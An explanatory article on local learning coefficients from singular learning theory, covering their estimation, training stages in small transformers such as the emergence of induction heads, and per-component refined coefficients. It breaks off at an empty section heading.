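# Locating which components of a neural network develop during training with local learning coefficients

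## What a learning coefficient measures

Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. Researchers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, at many training steps, measure each one, and look for when the measurements change. They rely most on the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how tightly the data constrain the network's weights. It comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators have developed over roughly two decades. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) defined the local version and introduced a way to estimate it for networks with millions of weights.

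The LLC describes a whole network. Since 2023, several groups have tried to assign a similar number to individual parts of a network, which would show where a new ability formed as well as when. Readers need to know what the LLC measures to judge those attempts.

### Weights and loss

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. In a language model, the input is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for every token that could come next. The loss at each position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. It is about 0.69 if that probability was 1/2 and about 2.3 if it was 1/10. Averaging this loss over everything the data source could produce gives the population loss L(w), where w is the full list of weights. The theory is about L(w), but nobody can compute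 it exactly, so training uses the average over n examples, Lₙ(w), instead.

L is like a landscape with one horizontal direction for each weight and the loss as the height. Training moves the network downhill. In a classical statistical problem such as linear regression, training would end at the single lowest point of a bowl, with the ground rising in every direction.

Many settings of a neural network's weights give the same predictions, so neural networks do not have bowls like that. For example, a ReLU, a common kind of hidden unit, outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights coming into a ReLU and halving the weights going out changes no prediction. In the podcast interview AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the researcher Daniel Murfet treats this example as real but rather boring, since every ReLU network has the symmetry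 everywhere. He cares more about changes that preserve predictions only at some weight settings and that differ with how the network has solved its task.

Statisticians call a model regular if no two weight settings give the same predictions and the predictions change at a nonzero rate whichever way the weights move. The Fisher information matrix records those rates. Every other model is singular, and much of textbook statistics does not apply to it. For example, the number of parameters is not a valid measure of a singular model's complexity. Comparing two networks weight by weight is also unreliable. Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023) point out in *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* that very different weights can implement the same function, and very similar weights can implement quite different ones.

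### Counting constrained directions by volume

The LLC replaces the parameter count with a measurement of volume. Let w₀ be the trained weights, and suppose they sit at a local minimum of L. Draw a small ball around w₀ in which no point has lower loss. Now choose a tolerance t and let V(t) be the volume of all the settings in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w₀) by less than t. As t shrinks towards zero, so does V(t), and Watanabe's theory gives the form of the law:

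V(t) ≈ c · t^λ · (log 1/t)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the LLC. The constant c and the multiplicity m, a whole number, are secondary. When m = 1, the logarithm drops out, leaving a power law.

Halving the tolerance then multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ). One bit of information halves a set of possibilities, so specifying the weights to within half the previous error takes about λ more bits. Each halving keeps one sixteenth of the acceptable settings when λ = 4 and about 84 percent when λ = ¼. When λ is low, many nearby settings remain nearly as good however small the tolerance becomes.

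If the loss near the minimum is w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss below t fill a disc of radius √t. Its area is πt, so the exponent λ is 1. With d squares, the settings fill a d-dimensional ball whose volume is proportional to t^(d/2), so λ = d/2. Each squared direction adds ½ to λ. Murfet's example has ten weights but only eight squares. The other two weights can vary within the neighbourhood without changing the loss, so they multiply the volume by a constant and don't change the exponent. Therefore λ = 8/2 = 4, whereas ten squares would give 5.

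Some directions lie between these extremes. If the loss rises as w⁴ along a weight w, then w can range up to t^(1/4) on either side, which is much wider than √t when t is small. Such a direction adds ¼. This direction and the unused one, which adds 0, are both called degenerate because moving the weights along them either leaves the loss unchanged or changes it more slowly than quadratically.

| Loss near the minimum | Weights | λ | Volume left after halving t |
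|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| eight squares, two weights unused | 10 | 4 | 6% |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| (u + v)² | 2 | ½ | 71% |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 2 | ¼ | 84% |

In the last two rows, adding up contributions weight by weight fails. The loss (u + v)² comes from *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026). Raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the low-loss region is a strip whose width scales as √t. Both weights are in use, but the data constrain only their sum. The loss w₁²w₂⁴, which Lau and colleagues use, is zero along both axes, so its low-loss region is a cross. The width of one arm scales as t^(1/2) and the other as t^(1/4). For small t, the wider arm holds nearly all the volume, so its exponent determines the learning coefficient, λ = ¼.

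The learning coefficient λ does not depend on the steepness of the loss. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the example of the loss aw₁² + bw₂² + cw₃², where λ = 3/2 for all positive a, b and c. Multiplying a, b or c by 100 cuts the volume tenfold at every tolerance but leaves the exponent unchanged. For this reason, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues warn against thinking of the LLC as the breadth of a basin. This insensitivity to steepness also spares the LLC a problem that has undermined curvature-based measures, which change under the ReLU rescaling described above even though the network computes the same function. Lau and colleagues prove that λ does not change under any smooth, invertible reparametrization of the weights near the minimum.

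The LLC also measures complexity relative to a particular architecture. Lau and colleagues construct a model with a single weight w that computes w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. At w = 1 the model computes the simple function and λ = 1/2. At w = 0 it computes the lookup table and λ = 1/16. The lookup table has the lower LLC because this model can express it with almost no precision in w. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived and hope that real networks behave more sensibly, but they offer that as a direction for research.

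### Estimating it

Mathematicians know λ exactly for only a few families of models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) lists mixture models, three-layer perceptrons, restricted Boltzmann machines and deep linear networks among them, and adds an algorithm for any polynomial in two variables. In *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, Graziani (2026) finds that for polynomial networks, at suitably well-behaved points, λ is half the difference between the number of weights and the dimension of the architecture's symmetry group. The earlier example with ten weights and eight squares follows the same rule, with the two unused weights in place of the symmetries. No such formula exists for a transformer trained on text, so researchers estimate λ instead.

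The estimator of Lau and colleagues perturbs the trained weights at random and records how much the loss goes up:

λ̂ = nβ × [average of Lₙ(w) over the draws − Lₙ(w₀)]

The draws come from the local posterior, a probability distribution that favours weight settings with low loss that lie close to the trained ones:

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w₀‖² )

Ji and colleagues compare this to dropping marbles near the bottom of a valley and noting how high each comes to rest. The case of a single weight, with γ set aside, shows most clearly why the average height should reveal an exponent. If the loss is aw², the draws follow a bell curve with variance 1/(2anβ), so the average excess loss is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives ½ regardless of the steepness a. The same calculation gives ¼ for a loss of aw⁴ and 0 for an unused weight, matching the volume count for each direction.

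For a general network, the justification comes from the free energy, which is the negative logarithm of the total weight that Bayesian inference gives to a neighbourhood of w₀. For large n it behaves as nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n, where the first term penalises error and the second penalises complexity in proportion to λ. Wang and Murfet (2026) conclude in *Patterning* that, among solutions with equal loss, the Bayesian posterior favours the one with the lower LLC. They describe the idea that ordinary training has the same preference as a hypothesis with some support.

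The inverse temperature β in the local posterior always appears multiplied by n, the number of examples, so setting β = 2 would amount to using every example twice. Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n, which makes nβ about 72,000 for a million examples. Hoogland and colleagues preferred a higher temperature for their small language model and used the batch size, 100 examples, in place of n, which makes nβ about 22. At this higher temperature, the sampled weights tend to have higher loss.

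The other setting, γ, controls how strongly each draw is pulled back towards the trained weights. The papers call it the localization strength, which has nothing to do with locating abilities in a network. Without this pull, the draws could drift into a different valley of the loss. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), which proposes a rival measure of volume, calls such a term ad hoc, and the term does change the estimate. Ji and colleagues give a formula for quadratic losses, in which a direction with loss ½hw² adds ½ · nβh/(nβh + γ) to the estimate, compared with ½ without the pull. When γ equals nβh, the direction adds ¼, the same as a direction in which the loss really does grow as the fourth power of w.

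To obtain the draws, researchers use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Ordinary training takes a small batch of data, works out which way is downhill, and steps that way. SGLD does the same, then adds the pull of the spring and a random kick:

change in w = (ε/2) × [−nβ × (slope of the batch loss) + γ(w₀ − w)] + Gaussian noise of variance ε

The noise makes the weights drift along directions in which the loss barely changes, and the gradient pushes them back when the loss rises. After enough small steps of size ε, the weight settings visited resemble draws from the local posterior, and the estimator uses their average loss. For the two-layer language model of Hoogland and colleagues, which has about 3 million weights, this took 20 separate runs of 200 steps at every checkpoint, and about 200 GPU hours in total.

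The best check on the accuracy of these estimates uses deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together with no nonlinearity between them. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the loss landscapes of these networks are highly degenerate and their λ is known. Lau and colleagues generated between 54 and 100 random networks at each of six sizes, from about a thousand weights to 100 million, and their estimates followed the theoretical values across the whole range. Each run took 10,000 to 50,000 steps, and the estimates used only the last tenth. For transformers, the true λ is unknown. The definition also requires a local minimum, and a network halfway through training may not be at one. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore claim only that the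 ordering of their estimates is probably right, which is enough for comparing checkpoints.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, keeps a list of numbers for each token position. Each layer reads these lists and adds the result of its computation to them. The running total is called the residual stream, and earlier parts of the network use it to pass information to later ones.

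Attention heads and MLP layers write to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions. At each token, it divides its attention among that token and the earlier ones, and copies information from them in those proportions. An MLP layer, which is a feed-forward block, works on each position separately. In most of this research, a component means one head or one MLP, together with its weights. Pythia-1B, a public model with about a billion weights, has 16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components. The small model of Hoogland and colleagues has two layers of eight heads and no MLPs.

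Some heads have functions that are easy to describe. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one. An induction head continues a sequence by copying. If a text has mentioned "Ada Okafor" and later reaches "Ada" again, the induction head attends to "Okafor" and makes it more likely to be predicted next. It finds "Okafor" using a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which stores the information at "Okafor" that the word before it was "Ada". Researchers detect induction heads by feeding the model the same list of tokens twice in a row. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), the list has 1,000 tokens, and a head's induction score is its average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed the same token in the first.

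Ablation tests whether the network depends on a component. The experimenter replaces the component's output with zeros or with its average over many inputs, then measures how much worse the predictions become. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used zeros in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. When *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed eight previous-token heads from Pythia-1B, accuracy on an artificial induction test fell from 4.05 percent to zero, while removing a matched set of random heads gave 4.40 percent. The starting accuracy was low, but the contrast fits the account that the two heads work as a pair.

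Ablation gives a separate result for each component, whereas the LLC is one number for all the weights together. It is hard to divide among components because values measured separately need not add up to the whole. If u in the loss (u + v)² belongs to one head and v to another, the pair has λ = ½. With either weight fixed, the loss is a square in the other, so each weight also has λ = ½ on its own, and the shares add up to twice the whole. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ has λ = ¼, but fixing either weight at zero makes the loss zero for every value of the other, so both shares are 0. Wang and colleagues nevertheless measure a component by freezing everything outside it, which leaves open what it means for one part of a network to have a share of λ.

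## 2023 to early 2024: finding when structure forms, but not where

In July 2023, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues posted a research agenda, *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, on the forum LessWrong. They observed that some abilities appear abruptly during training, and called these changes phase transitions, a term from physics. Induction heads were one of their two main examples. Their working hypothesis was that enough of a network's knowledge and computation forms in phase transitions to organise the study of networks around them, though they did not expect all of it to form this way. If so, researchers could explain a trained network one transition at a time, much as embryologists explain an adult animal by the steps of its development.

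The agenda aimed to detect when structure changes, "localize these changes to a subset of the weights", and relate each change to the other structures in the network. Evaluators would then know when and where to look. In the best case, developers could stop a training run while a dangerous ability was forming.

The group had the LLC for the first goal. Their plan for the second was to sort the weights at each transition into state variables, control variables and irrelevant weights, but they had no method for doing this. They wrote that they did not yet know how to invent finer measurements, and they left new tools to a second phase of work, after six months of checks on known examples.

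They also listed ways the agenda could fail. Phase transitions might account for only a few of the important structures, or happen almost constantly in some part of the weights. The structures they produce might be too isolated from each other to add up to an understanding of the whole network. The last risk, which bears directly on localisation, was that a typical transition might involve most of the network, so researchers would have to interpret everything again each time. The group cited two kinds of evidence against this risk, namely experiments in which networks learned well while confined to a very low-dimensional subspace of their weights, and the success of pruning, which deletes weights. The subspace results are weaker evidence than they seem, because a single direction in weight space can involve every weight, so a low-dimensional change can still be spread over every head.

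Readers of the agenda by Hoogland and colleagues disagreed about how much attention phase transitions deserve. John Wentworth thought the post undersold them. He argued that a network changes slowly enough between transitions for observers to extrapolate, so the transitions are where safety problems can arise without warning. Vanessa Kosoy, in a later and largely favourable review, would have focused on generalisation, since singular learning theory might explain it with or without phase transitions. Bogdan Ionut Cirstea pointed to a simpler proposal by Naomi Saphra, that researchers repeat their existing analyses at several checkpoints. Hoogland replied that the first phase of the agenda would largely do this, but that the agenda differed by emphasising phase transitions as singular learning theory describes them.

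Mikhail Samin asked whether researchers could predict an ability before its transition. He suspected that training spends some time building an algorithm before it is accurate enough to improve predictions, so that the visible jump is only the end of the process. Murfet found this reasonable. In his limited experience, the learning coefficient changed before the loss did, but he did not know whether it changed early enough to detect a structure as it began to form.

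### From Bayesian inference to gradient descent

The theory behind the agenda is about Bayesian inference, which spreads probability over all possible weight settings and revises it as data arrive. Of two regions of the loss landscape, the one with the lower free energy holds more of the probability. Free energy is nL + λ log n plus a constant that depends partly on the prior, where n is the number of examples, L is the region's loss and λ is its LLC. If region B has a lower loss but a higher LLC than region A, A can still hold more of the probability when there are few examples, because it is simpler. The loss term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only as log n, so B eventually overtakes A in what is called a Bayesian phase transition.

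Gradient descent has only one weight setting at a time, so it has no probability to redistribute. In the agenda, Hoogland and colleagues conceded that a training run resembles a single particle, for which physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition. They still conjectured that most of the jumps reported in training are phase transitions in the Bayesian sense, because the same landscape shapes both gradient descent and Bayesian learning.

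In May 2024, Murfet was still cautious about applying the Bayesian theory to training by gradient descent. He said on AXRP that this "is not a theoretically justified step at this point in some rigorous sense", but that researchers could assume the two processes are similar and test the resulting prediction. He added that even the Bayesian predictions need testing, because the free energy formula describes very large n and the terms it leaves out could prevent a transition in a real system. Kosoy identified the same gap in her review. Because exact Bayesian inference is computationally intractable, she suggested extending the theory to gradient descent or another algorithm that a computer can run.

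### A network small enough to draw

The first thorough test used a network with 18 weights. In the toy model of superposition, a network receives six numbers, compresses them to two, and tries to reconstruct the original six. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied the case where only one of the six inputs is nonzero at a time. The network computes

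output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where x is the input, W is a matrix with two rows and six columns, and b is a list of six constants called biases. Each column of W holds two numbers, so it can be drawn as an arrow in the plane, one arrow for each input.

Chen and colleagues derived an exact formula for the population loss and proved that certain regular polygons are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero. In the 5-gon, five arrows of equal length point to the corners of a regular pentagon, and the network always outputs zero for the sixth input. In a variant called the 5⁺-gon, the network instead always outputs 1/12 for the sixth input, which is the input's average value. In the 6-gon, all six inputs have an arrow.

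| Solution | Output for the sixth input | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | always 0 | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5⁺-gon | always 1/12 | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | reconstructed from its own arrow | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

Here λ is half the number of directions in which changing the weights affects the loss. Rotating all the arrows together never changes the output, so at most 17 of the 18 directions can matter, which gives 17/2 = 8.5 for the 6-gon. In the 5-gon, the sixth arrow's two coordinates and its bias can also vary without changing the loss, as long as the arrow stays short and the bias negative. That leaves 14 directions, so λ is 14/2 = 7. Going from the 5-gon to the 6-gon therefore raises λ by 1.5, and the whole increase comes from those three weights.

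Going from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon also raises λ by 1.5 through the same three weights, although the network has learned something different. The LLC gives only the total, but Chen and colleagues could tell the two changes apart because they had formulas for the solutions and could draw every arrow.

With these values, the free energy formula predicts that the Bayesian posterior should switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon at about 601 examples. Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior at many values of n, using ten datasets for each, and found that the switch happened between 600 and 700 examples. Below about 400 examples, their method of sorting samples into polygons became unreliable, so agreement with the formula in that range is weaker evidence.

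They then trained the network by gradient descent. In one set of runs, they started it near a solution with high loss to make transitions easier to see. The loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly. The plateaus matched the polygons in their catalogue. In the run they present as typical, the number of inputs with a working arrow rose from three to four to five, and at each step the loss fell and the estimated LLC rose. They saw the same pattern of plateaus in 400 further runs that started from samples of the posterior.

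However, training and Bayesian inference did not go through the same transitions. Chen and colleagues never saw gradient descent go from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, the clearest of the Bayesian transitions. They state that neither kind of transition has to imply the other, since two solutions may be far apart or separated by a high barrier. They proposed a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which says that every transition in training has a Bayesian counterpart between the same two solutions. Their free energy calculations supported it for all but two of the transitions they observed in training. In the two doubtful cases, the Bayesian transition would happen at such small n that the constants in the formula could decide the outcome.

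### Five stages in a small language model

In 2024, Hoogland and colleagues applied the same idea to two transformers, although a language model has too many weights to draw and nobody has a list of its possible solutions. One was the two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned linear regression from examples in its input. Each input was a list of number pairs (x, y) generated by a hidden linear rule plus noise. The network had to predict y for the next x. Every list had a new rule, so the network could do well only by working out the rule from the list.

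The researchers estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout training and looked for plateaus in the curve. In the toy model, the LLC is level while the network stays at one solution and jumps when it moves to another. They expected larger models to change more gradually, with short pauses between changes, and used those pauses as boundaries between stages. To find the boundaries, they fitted a smooth curve to the estimates and calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step. They placed a boundary where the slope reached zero, or where its absolute value reached a minimum below a small threshold.

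This procedure does not require knowing what the network is learning, but the boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the threshold, and the use of a logarithmic time scale. The LLC is strictly defined only at a local minimum, but the estimates were still stable elsewhere when the pull towards the trained weights was strong enough. Hoogland and colleagues say that explaining this stability is an open theoretical problem.

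For the language model, the curve gave five stages:

| Stage | Training steps | What the model learned | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | to predict the next token from the current one | predictions close to the frequencies of token pairs |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | common sequences of three or four tokens, and the use of position | lower loss on those sequences; higher loss without position information |
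| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | the first part of the induction mechanism | more attention to the previous token in two first-layer heads |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | the rest of the induction mechanism | more attention to earlier copies of a token in two second-layer heads |
| LM5 | from 17,000 | nothing that the researchers could identify | none |

Hoogland and colleagues filled in the last two columns using separate tests rather than the LLC. Many of these tests were designed for structures that Olsson and colleagues had already described. For LM1, they counted how often each token follows another in the training data and compared those frequencies with the model's predictions. The match was closest near the end of the stage. For LM2, they collected 1,000 common sequences of each length and divided the model's ordinary loss at the same position by its loss on the final token of each sequence.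 The ratio rose sharply for sequences of three and four tokens, such as "Linux", which this model reads as "L", "in" and "ux". Setting the position information to zero made almost no difference to the loss before LM2 but raised it afterwards.

For LM3 and LM4, the researchers fed the model 10,000 sequences of random tokens and recorded where each head attended. Heads 2 and 5 in the first layer began attending to the previous token, and heads 7 and 8 in the second layer began attending from a repeated token back to its first appearance. Over the same period, the model became better at using earlier text, which the researchers measured by subtracting its loss at the 50th token from its loss at the 500th. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, it became much better at completing the name "Dursley" after the first occurrence.

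These tests show that the stages are meaningful, but they do not exactly match the periods when structures form. Attention to the previous token continued to rise through LM4. Hoogland and colleagues also compared the directions in which first-layer heads write to the residual stream with the directions that second-layer heads use to choose where to attend. For the heads that later formed the induction mechanism, these directions began to overlap during LM2, before the mechanism was detectable in attention patterns or predictions. This fits Samin's suspicion that a structure starts to form well before it has a visible effect.

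The stages were fairly repeatable. In five training runs with different random starting points, LM1 to LM4 appeared every time, while LM5 split into further stages in three of them. The regression transformer also went through five stages in all five of its runs. It first learned to predict zero, the best guess without using the examples, and then learned to use them. The LLC fell in its third and fourth stages. Hoogland and colleagues found that many weights in the final normalisation layer, which rescales the residual stream, had gone to zero, and they conjecture that this explains part of the fall. The curvature measures they calculated for comparison detected only one of the four stage boundaries in this model.

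### One curve for sixteen heads

The language model's LLC also fell during LM3, which the researchers could explain only by suggesting that the heads might be interacting. A single LLC curve could not show which of the sixteen heads had become simpler, or whether some had become simpler while others grew more complex. The researchers identified four heads with attention tests, but only because they already knew what an induction mechanism looks like. An unfamiliar structure could have changed the LLC without giving them any clue to where it was.

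The same difficulty arises in a much smaller transformer. *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers* describes a one-layer model with two heads that learns to sort lists of numbers. The LLC of the whole model falls at around step 1,000, just as the two heads divide the range of numbers between them. The two researchers say they lack conclusive evidence that this division of labour makes the model simpler, though the timing suggests it. A version with only one head, which cannot divide the work, also shows a fall, though a somewhat weaker one. Across their variants, the size of the fall was not proportional to the degree of specialisation.

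A single curve for the whole network is even harder to interpret in larger models. Murfet told AXRP that preliminary results for GPT-2 Small, a model many times larger, showed broadly similar stages. But he expected few changes to affect a whole large network at once. While one part goes through a transition, another may be steadily memorising the names of US presidents, so the total never levels off. He reasoned that if phase transitions matter at that scale, most of them must be confined to some of the weights, and perhaps to some of the data. His group had therefore begun to freeze all the weights outside a single head and estimate a learning coefficient for that head alone.

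## Late 2024: a learning coefficient for one component

In October 2024, Wang and colleagues published two changes to the LLC, which they called refinements. One confines the measurement to a chosen part of the network, and the other replaces the data used to compute the loss. The paper later appeared in the proceedings of ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. In *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, another episode of AXRP, Hoogland, a co-author, told Filan that researchers can refine the LLC by changing the dataset, or by freezing some weights and measuring the rest. He found the naming "kind of unfortunate". The group had also used "restricted" for the same idea.

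### Holding the rest of the network still

We write V for the weights of one component, such as an attention head, and U for all the other weights in the network. For a head in Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues take V to be the head's slices of four weight matrices, plus three lists of biases. At a given checkpoint, the trained values of V and U are v₀ and u₀.

Now hold U at u₀ and let only V vary. The loss becomes a function of V alone, L(u₀, v), which is a slice through the full landscape. Take a neighbourhood B of v₀ so small that no setting of V inside it has a lower loss than v₀. For a tolerance t, let vol(t) be the volume of the settings in B whose loss exceeds the loss at v₀ by less than t. The weight-refined LLC is

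λ(V) = − lim log₂ [ vol(t/2) / vol(t) ]  as t → 0

This is the same exponent as for a whole network, but with the volume measured in fewer dimensions, so if V contains every weight, the result is the ordinary LLC. V can also be a group of components, such as the two heads that Wang and colleagues measured together in one experiment.

The data-refined LLC replaces L with L′, the average loss on a different distribution of text, such as computer code. The network's trained weights stay the same. A researcher can combine the two refinements, for example to measure one head on code. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues took the new data from another model, scoring their two-layer transformer by how far its predictions were from those of a one-layer transformer. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive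 otherwise.

The estimator needs little modification. It still multiplies nβ by the average rise in loss, but the draws now come from a local posterior over V alone:

p(v) ∝ exp( −nβ L′ₙ(u₀, v) − (γ/2)‖v − v₀‖² )

SGLD produces the draws as before, except that Wang and colleagues project each step onto V, which keeps U fixed. The estimator uses batches from the chosen data both to compute the steps and to average the loss. For their two-layer language model, Wang and colleagues set nβ to 30, γ to 200 and the step size to 0.001, and took 200 draws in each of four independent runs.

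Freezing U also relaxes the requirement that the checkpoint be at a local minimum. For example, the loss v² − u² has no local minimum at the origin, because moving u lowers it. With u frozen at 0, the loss is v², which has its minimum there. A component can therefore have a well-defined coefficient at a checkpoint where the whole network has none. The checkpoint must still be at a local minimum with respect to the component's own weights, which may not be true for a head that is still learning.

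### What the number measures

Wang and colleagues describe the weight-refined LLC of a head as the amount of information needed to specify weights for that head that achieve a given relative improvement in the loss. If every weight in U is known exactly, specifying V takes about λ(V) more bits each time the permitted error halves. The coefficient measures how tightly the loss constrains V when the rest of the network is held fixed. It does not measure V's share of a total, because that would require letting the other weights vary too.

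A component's coefficient also does not measure the size of its effect. Ji and colleagues give the example of a model with one weight θ, whose trained value is 1, and whose output is sθ plus noise with a variance of 1. The loss is ½s²(θ − 1)², so the coefficient is ½ for every positive s. Setting the weight to zero raises the loss by s²/2, which is 0.005 when s = 0.1 and 50 when s = 10. Two components can thus have the same coefficient even though ablating one raises the loss ten thousand times as much as ablating the other.

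Estimates fall between these extremes because the pull towards the trained weights makes them depend partly on steepness. At the settings of Wang and colleagues, the formula of Ji and colleagues for quadratic losses gives a direction with loss ½hw² half of its exact value of ½ only when the curvature h reaches about 6.7. Some directions in Wang and colleagues' model are much steeper, with curvatures of up to about 5,000 in the whole network. But a shallow direction adds very little to the estimate, even though it adds a full ½ to the exact coefficient.

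### Why the parts need not sum to the whole

The coefficients of the parts can add up to more than the LLC of the whole, as they do for the loss (u + v)² discussed earlier. For other losses, the sum is equal to or less than the LLC of the whole. Ji and colleagues use (u + v)² and u²v² to make the same point. In the illustrative calculations below, each weight stands for a component, and both trained values are 0. These calculations apply the definition directly and are not results from Wang and colleagues.

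| Loss | u alone | v alone | Sum of the parts | Whole | Components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | independent |
| (u + v)² | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | redundant |
| u²v² | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | mutually dependent |

For u² + v², holding either weight at 0 leaves a single square, so each weight has a coefficient of ½. The pair has a coefficient of 1, the sum of the two. Wang and colleagues cite Watanabe's general result that learning coefficients add when the loss is a sum of terms that share no weights. In a network, u and v could belong to two heads that serve unrelated predictions, such as closing brackets and completing names, so that an error in one head doesn't affect an error in the other.

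For (u + v)², each weight alone again has a coefficient of ½, but so does the pair, because the data constrain only the sum of the weights. This would happen if two heads wrote the same information to the residual stream and later layers used only the total. If one head wrote slightly too much, the other could make up for it by writing less. Freezing either head prevents this, so the other seems to need exact weights, and adding the two coefficients counts the same constraint twice.

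For u²v², holding either weight at 0 makes the loss zero for every value of the other, so each has a coefficient of 0. When both vary, the loss is below t wherever the product uv is between −√t and √t. Within the square where u and v each run from −1 to 1, this region is a cross with area

4√t · (1 + ½ ln(1/t))

The power of t gives λ = ½, but the logarithm makes estimates approach this value slowly as t shrinks. At a tolerance of one millionth, halving t leaves 74 percent of the area, which would suggest a coefficient of 0.44. Lau and colleagues give a rule from Watanabe's theory that confirms the limit. For a product of even powers of the weights, λ is one divided by the largest power. Here both powers are 2, so λ = ½, and the logarithm appears because the powers are equal.

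A mechanism with two steps has this kind of loss. Let u be how strongly an early head stores some information, and v how strongly a later head uses it, so that the effect on the output is uv. Suppose the correct effect is zero and both weights are 0. Changing only u stores information that the later head doesn't use, and changing only v has no effect because no information is stored. The output changes only if both weights change, so when either is frozen at 0, the loss no longer constrains the other.

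Ji and colleagues derive the same loss from two components that back each other up. Their output is a + b − ab, and the trained values are a = b = 1. The output stays at 1 if one component drops to 0, but falls to 0 if both do. Writing u = a − 1 and v = b − 1, the squared error is u²v². They argue that measuring a group of components together can reveal structure that neither component shows alone. The coefficients are the same for the backup pair and the two-step mechanism, since the losses are identical. Ablating both components tells the two apart, because it reduces the backup pair's output to 0 but does not change the two-step mechanism, whose weights are already at 0.

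### A component's number can change while its weights stay fixed

The loss u²v² also shows that one component's coefficient can change when only another component has changed, which makes it harder to find where something developed. Suppose training moves u from 0 to 0.5 and leaves v at 0. The loss is still zero, and the network makes the same predictions as before. But with u held at 0.5, the loss in v is now 0.25v², so the coefficient of v has risen from 0 to ½ although v has not changed. In the two-step mechanism, this corresponds to the early head starting to store information, so the later head would now affect the output if it used that information.

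The coefficient of u is still 0 at this new point, because v is 0. Changing u raised the coefficient of v, whose weights stayed the same, and left u's own coefficient unchanged. The two coefficients now sum to ½, which is the coefficient of the whole, so whether the parts add up to the whole depends on where the weights are.

A real head goes through many changes at once, and its weights rarely stay fixed while the rest of the network trains. But the example shows that a jump in one head's curve means the loss has begun to constrain that head differently. The cause may be in the head, in the components that supply its input, or in those that use its output. To find which weights changed, researchers need to compare the checkpoints separately.

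### A limit for quadratic losses

Ji and colleagues prove that when the loss is exactly quadratic, the joint estimate for a group of components is at most the sum of the estimates for its members. The two are equal if the loss contains no product of weights from different components. Otherwise, the joint estimate is strictly smaller at any finite positive temperature and strength of pull.

The spread of the draws explains why. The pull towards the trained weights alone would give each weight a variance of 1/γ, and the data reduce this variance. For a quadratic loss, the estimate is half the sum of these reductions, each taken as a fraction of 1/γ. A weight therefore adds between 0, if the data don't constrain it, and ½, if they fix it completely. When the other components can also move, they can compensate for some changes in V, so V varies at least as much as it does when they are frozen.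 The reduction for each weight in V is therefore the same or smaller in the joint measurement.

The size of the gap depends on the settings. For (u + v)² with nβ = 30 and γ = 200, the formula gives 0.115 for each weight alone, 0.231 for their sum and 0.188 for the pair. The pair falls 19 percent short of the sum, compared with 50 percent for the exact coefficients. If γ is 20,000, the shortfall is only 0.3 percent, because the stronger pull toward the trained weights means that u and v can barely compensate for each other. A joint estimate close to the sum can therefore mean either that the components are independent or that the draws stayed too close to the trained weights to reveal the redundancy. Ji and colleagues later made this comparison for a group of heads in Pythia-1B.

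The inequality does not cover u²v², where the joint estimate exceeds the sum of the separate ones, because this loss has no quadratic part at the origin. A quadratic approximation would give 0 for u, v and the pair, which satisfies the inequality but leaves out the entire loss. The sampler uses the actual loss, which never rises when one weight moves and the other is held at 0, so each separate estimate is 0. When both weights move, their product is almost never zero, so the loss rises and the joint estimate is positive.

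When the loss is not quadratic, the sum of the parts' coefficients can also differ from the coefficient of the whole in the direction that the inequality allows. Ji and colleagues give the example (y + x²)², which is zero along the curve y = −x². The whole has a coefficient of ½, since the data fix only the combination y + x². Holding x at 0 leaves y², with a coefficient of ½, and holding y at 0 leaves x⁴, with a coefficient of ¼, so the parts sum to ¾. The coefficient of ¼ arises because the valley curves away from the x-axis slowly, so the loss rises slowly when only x changes. A component can thus have a degenerate direction of this kind even when the full loss rises quadratically away from its valley. The coefficients of the parts also depend on how researchers group the weights into components, although the coefficient of the whole does not.

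### When the data change

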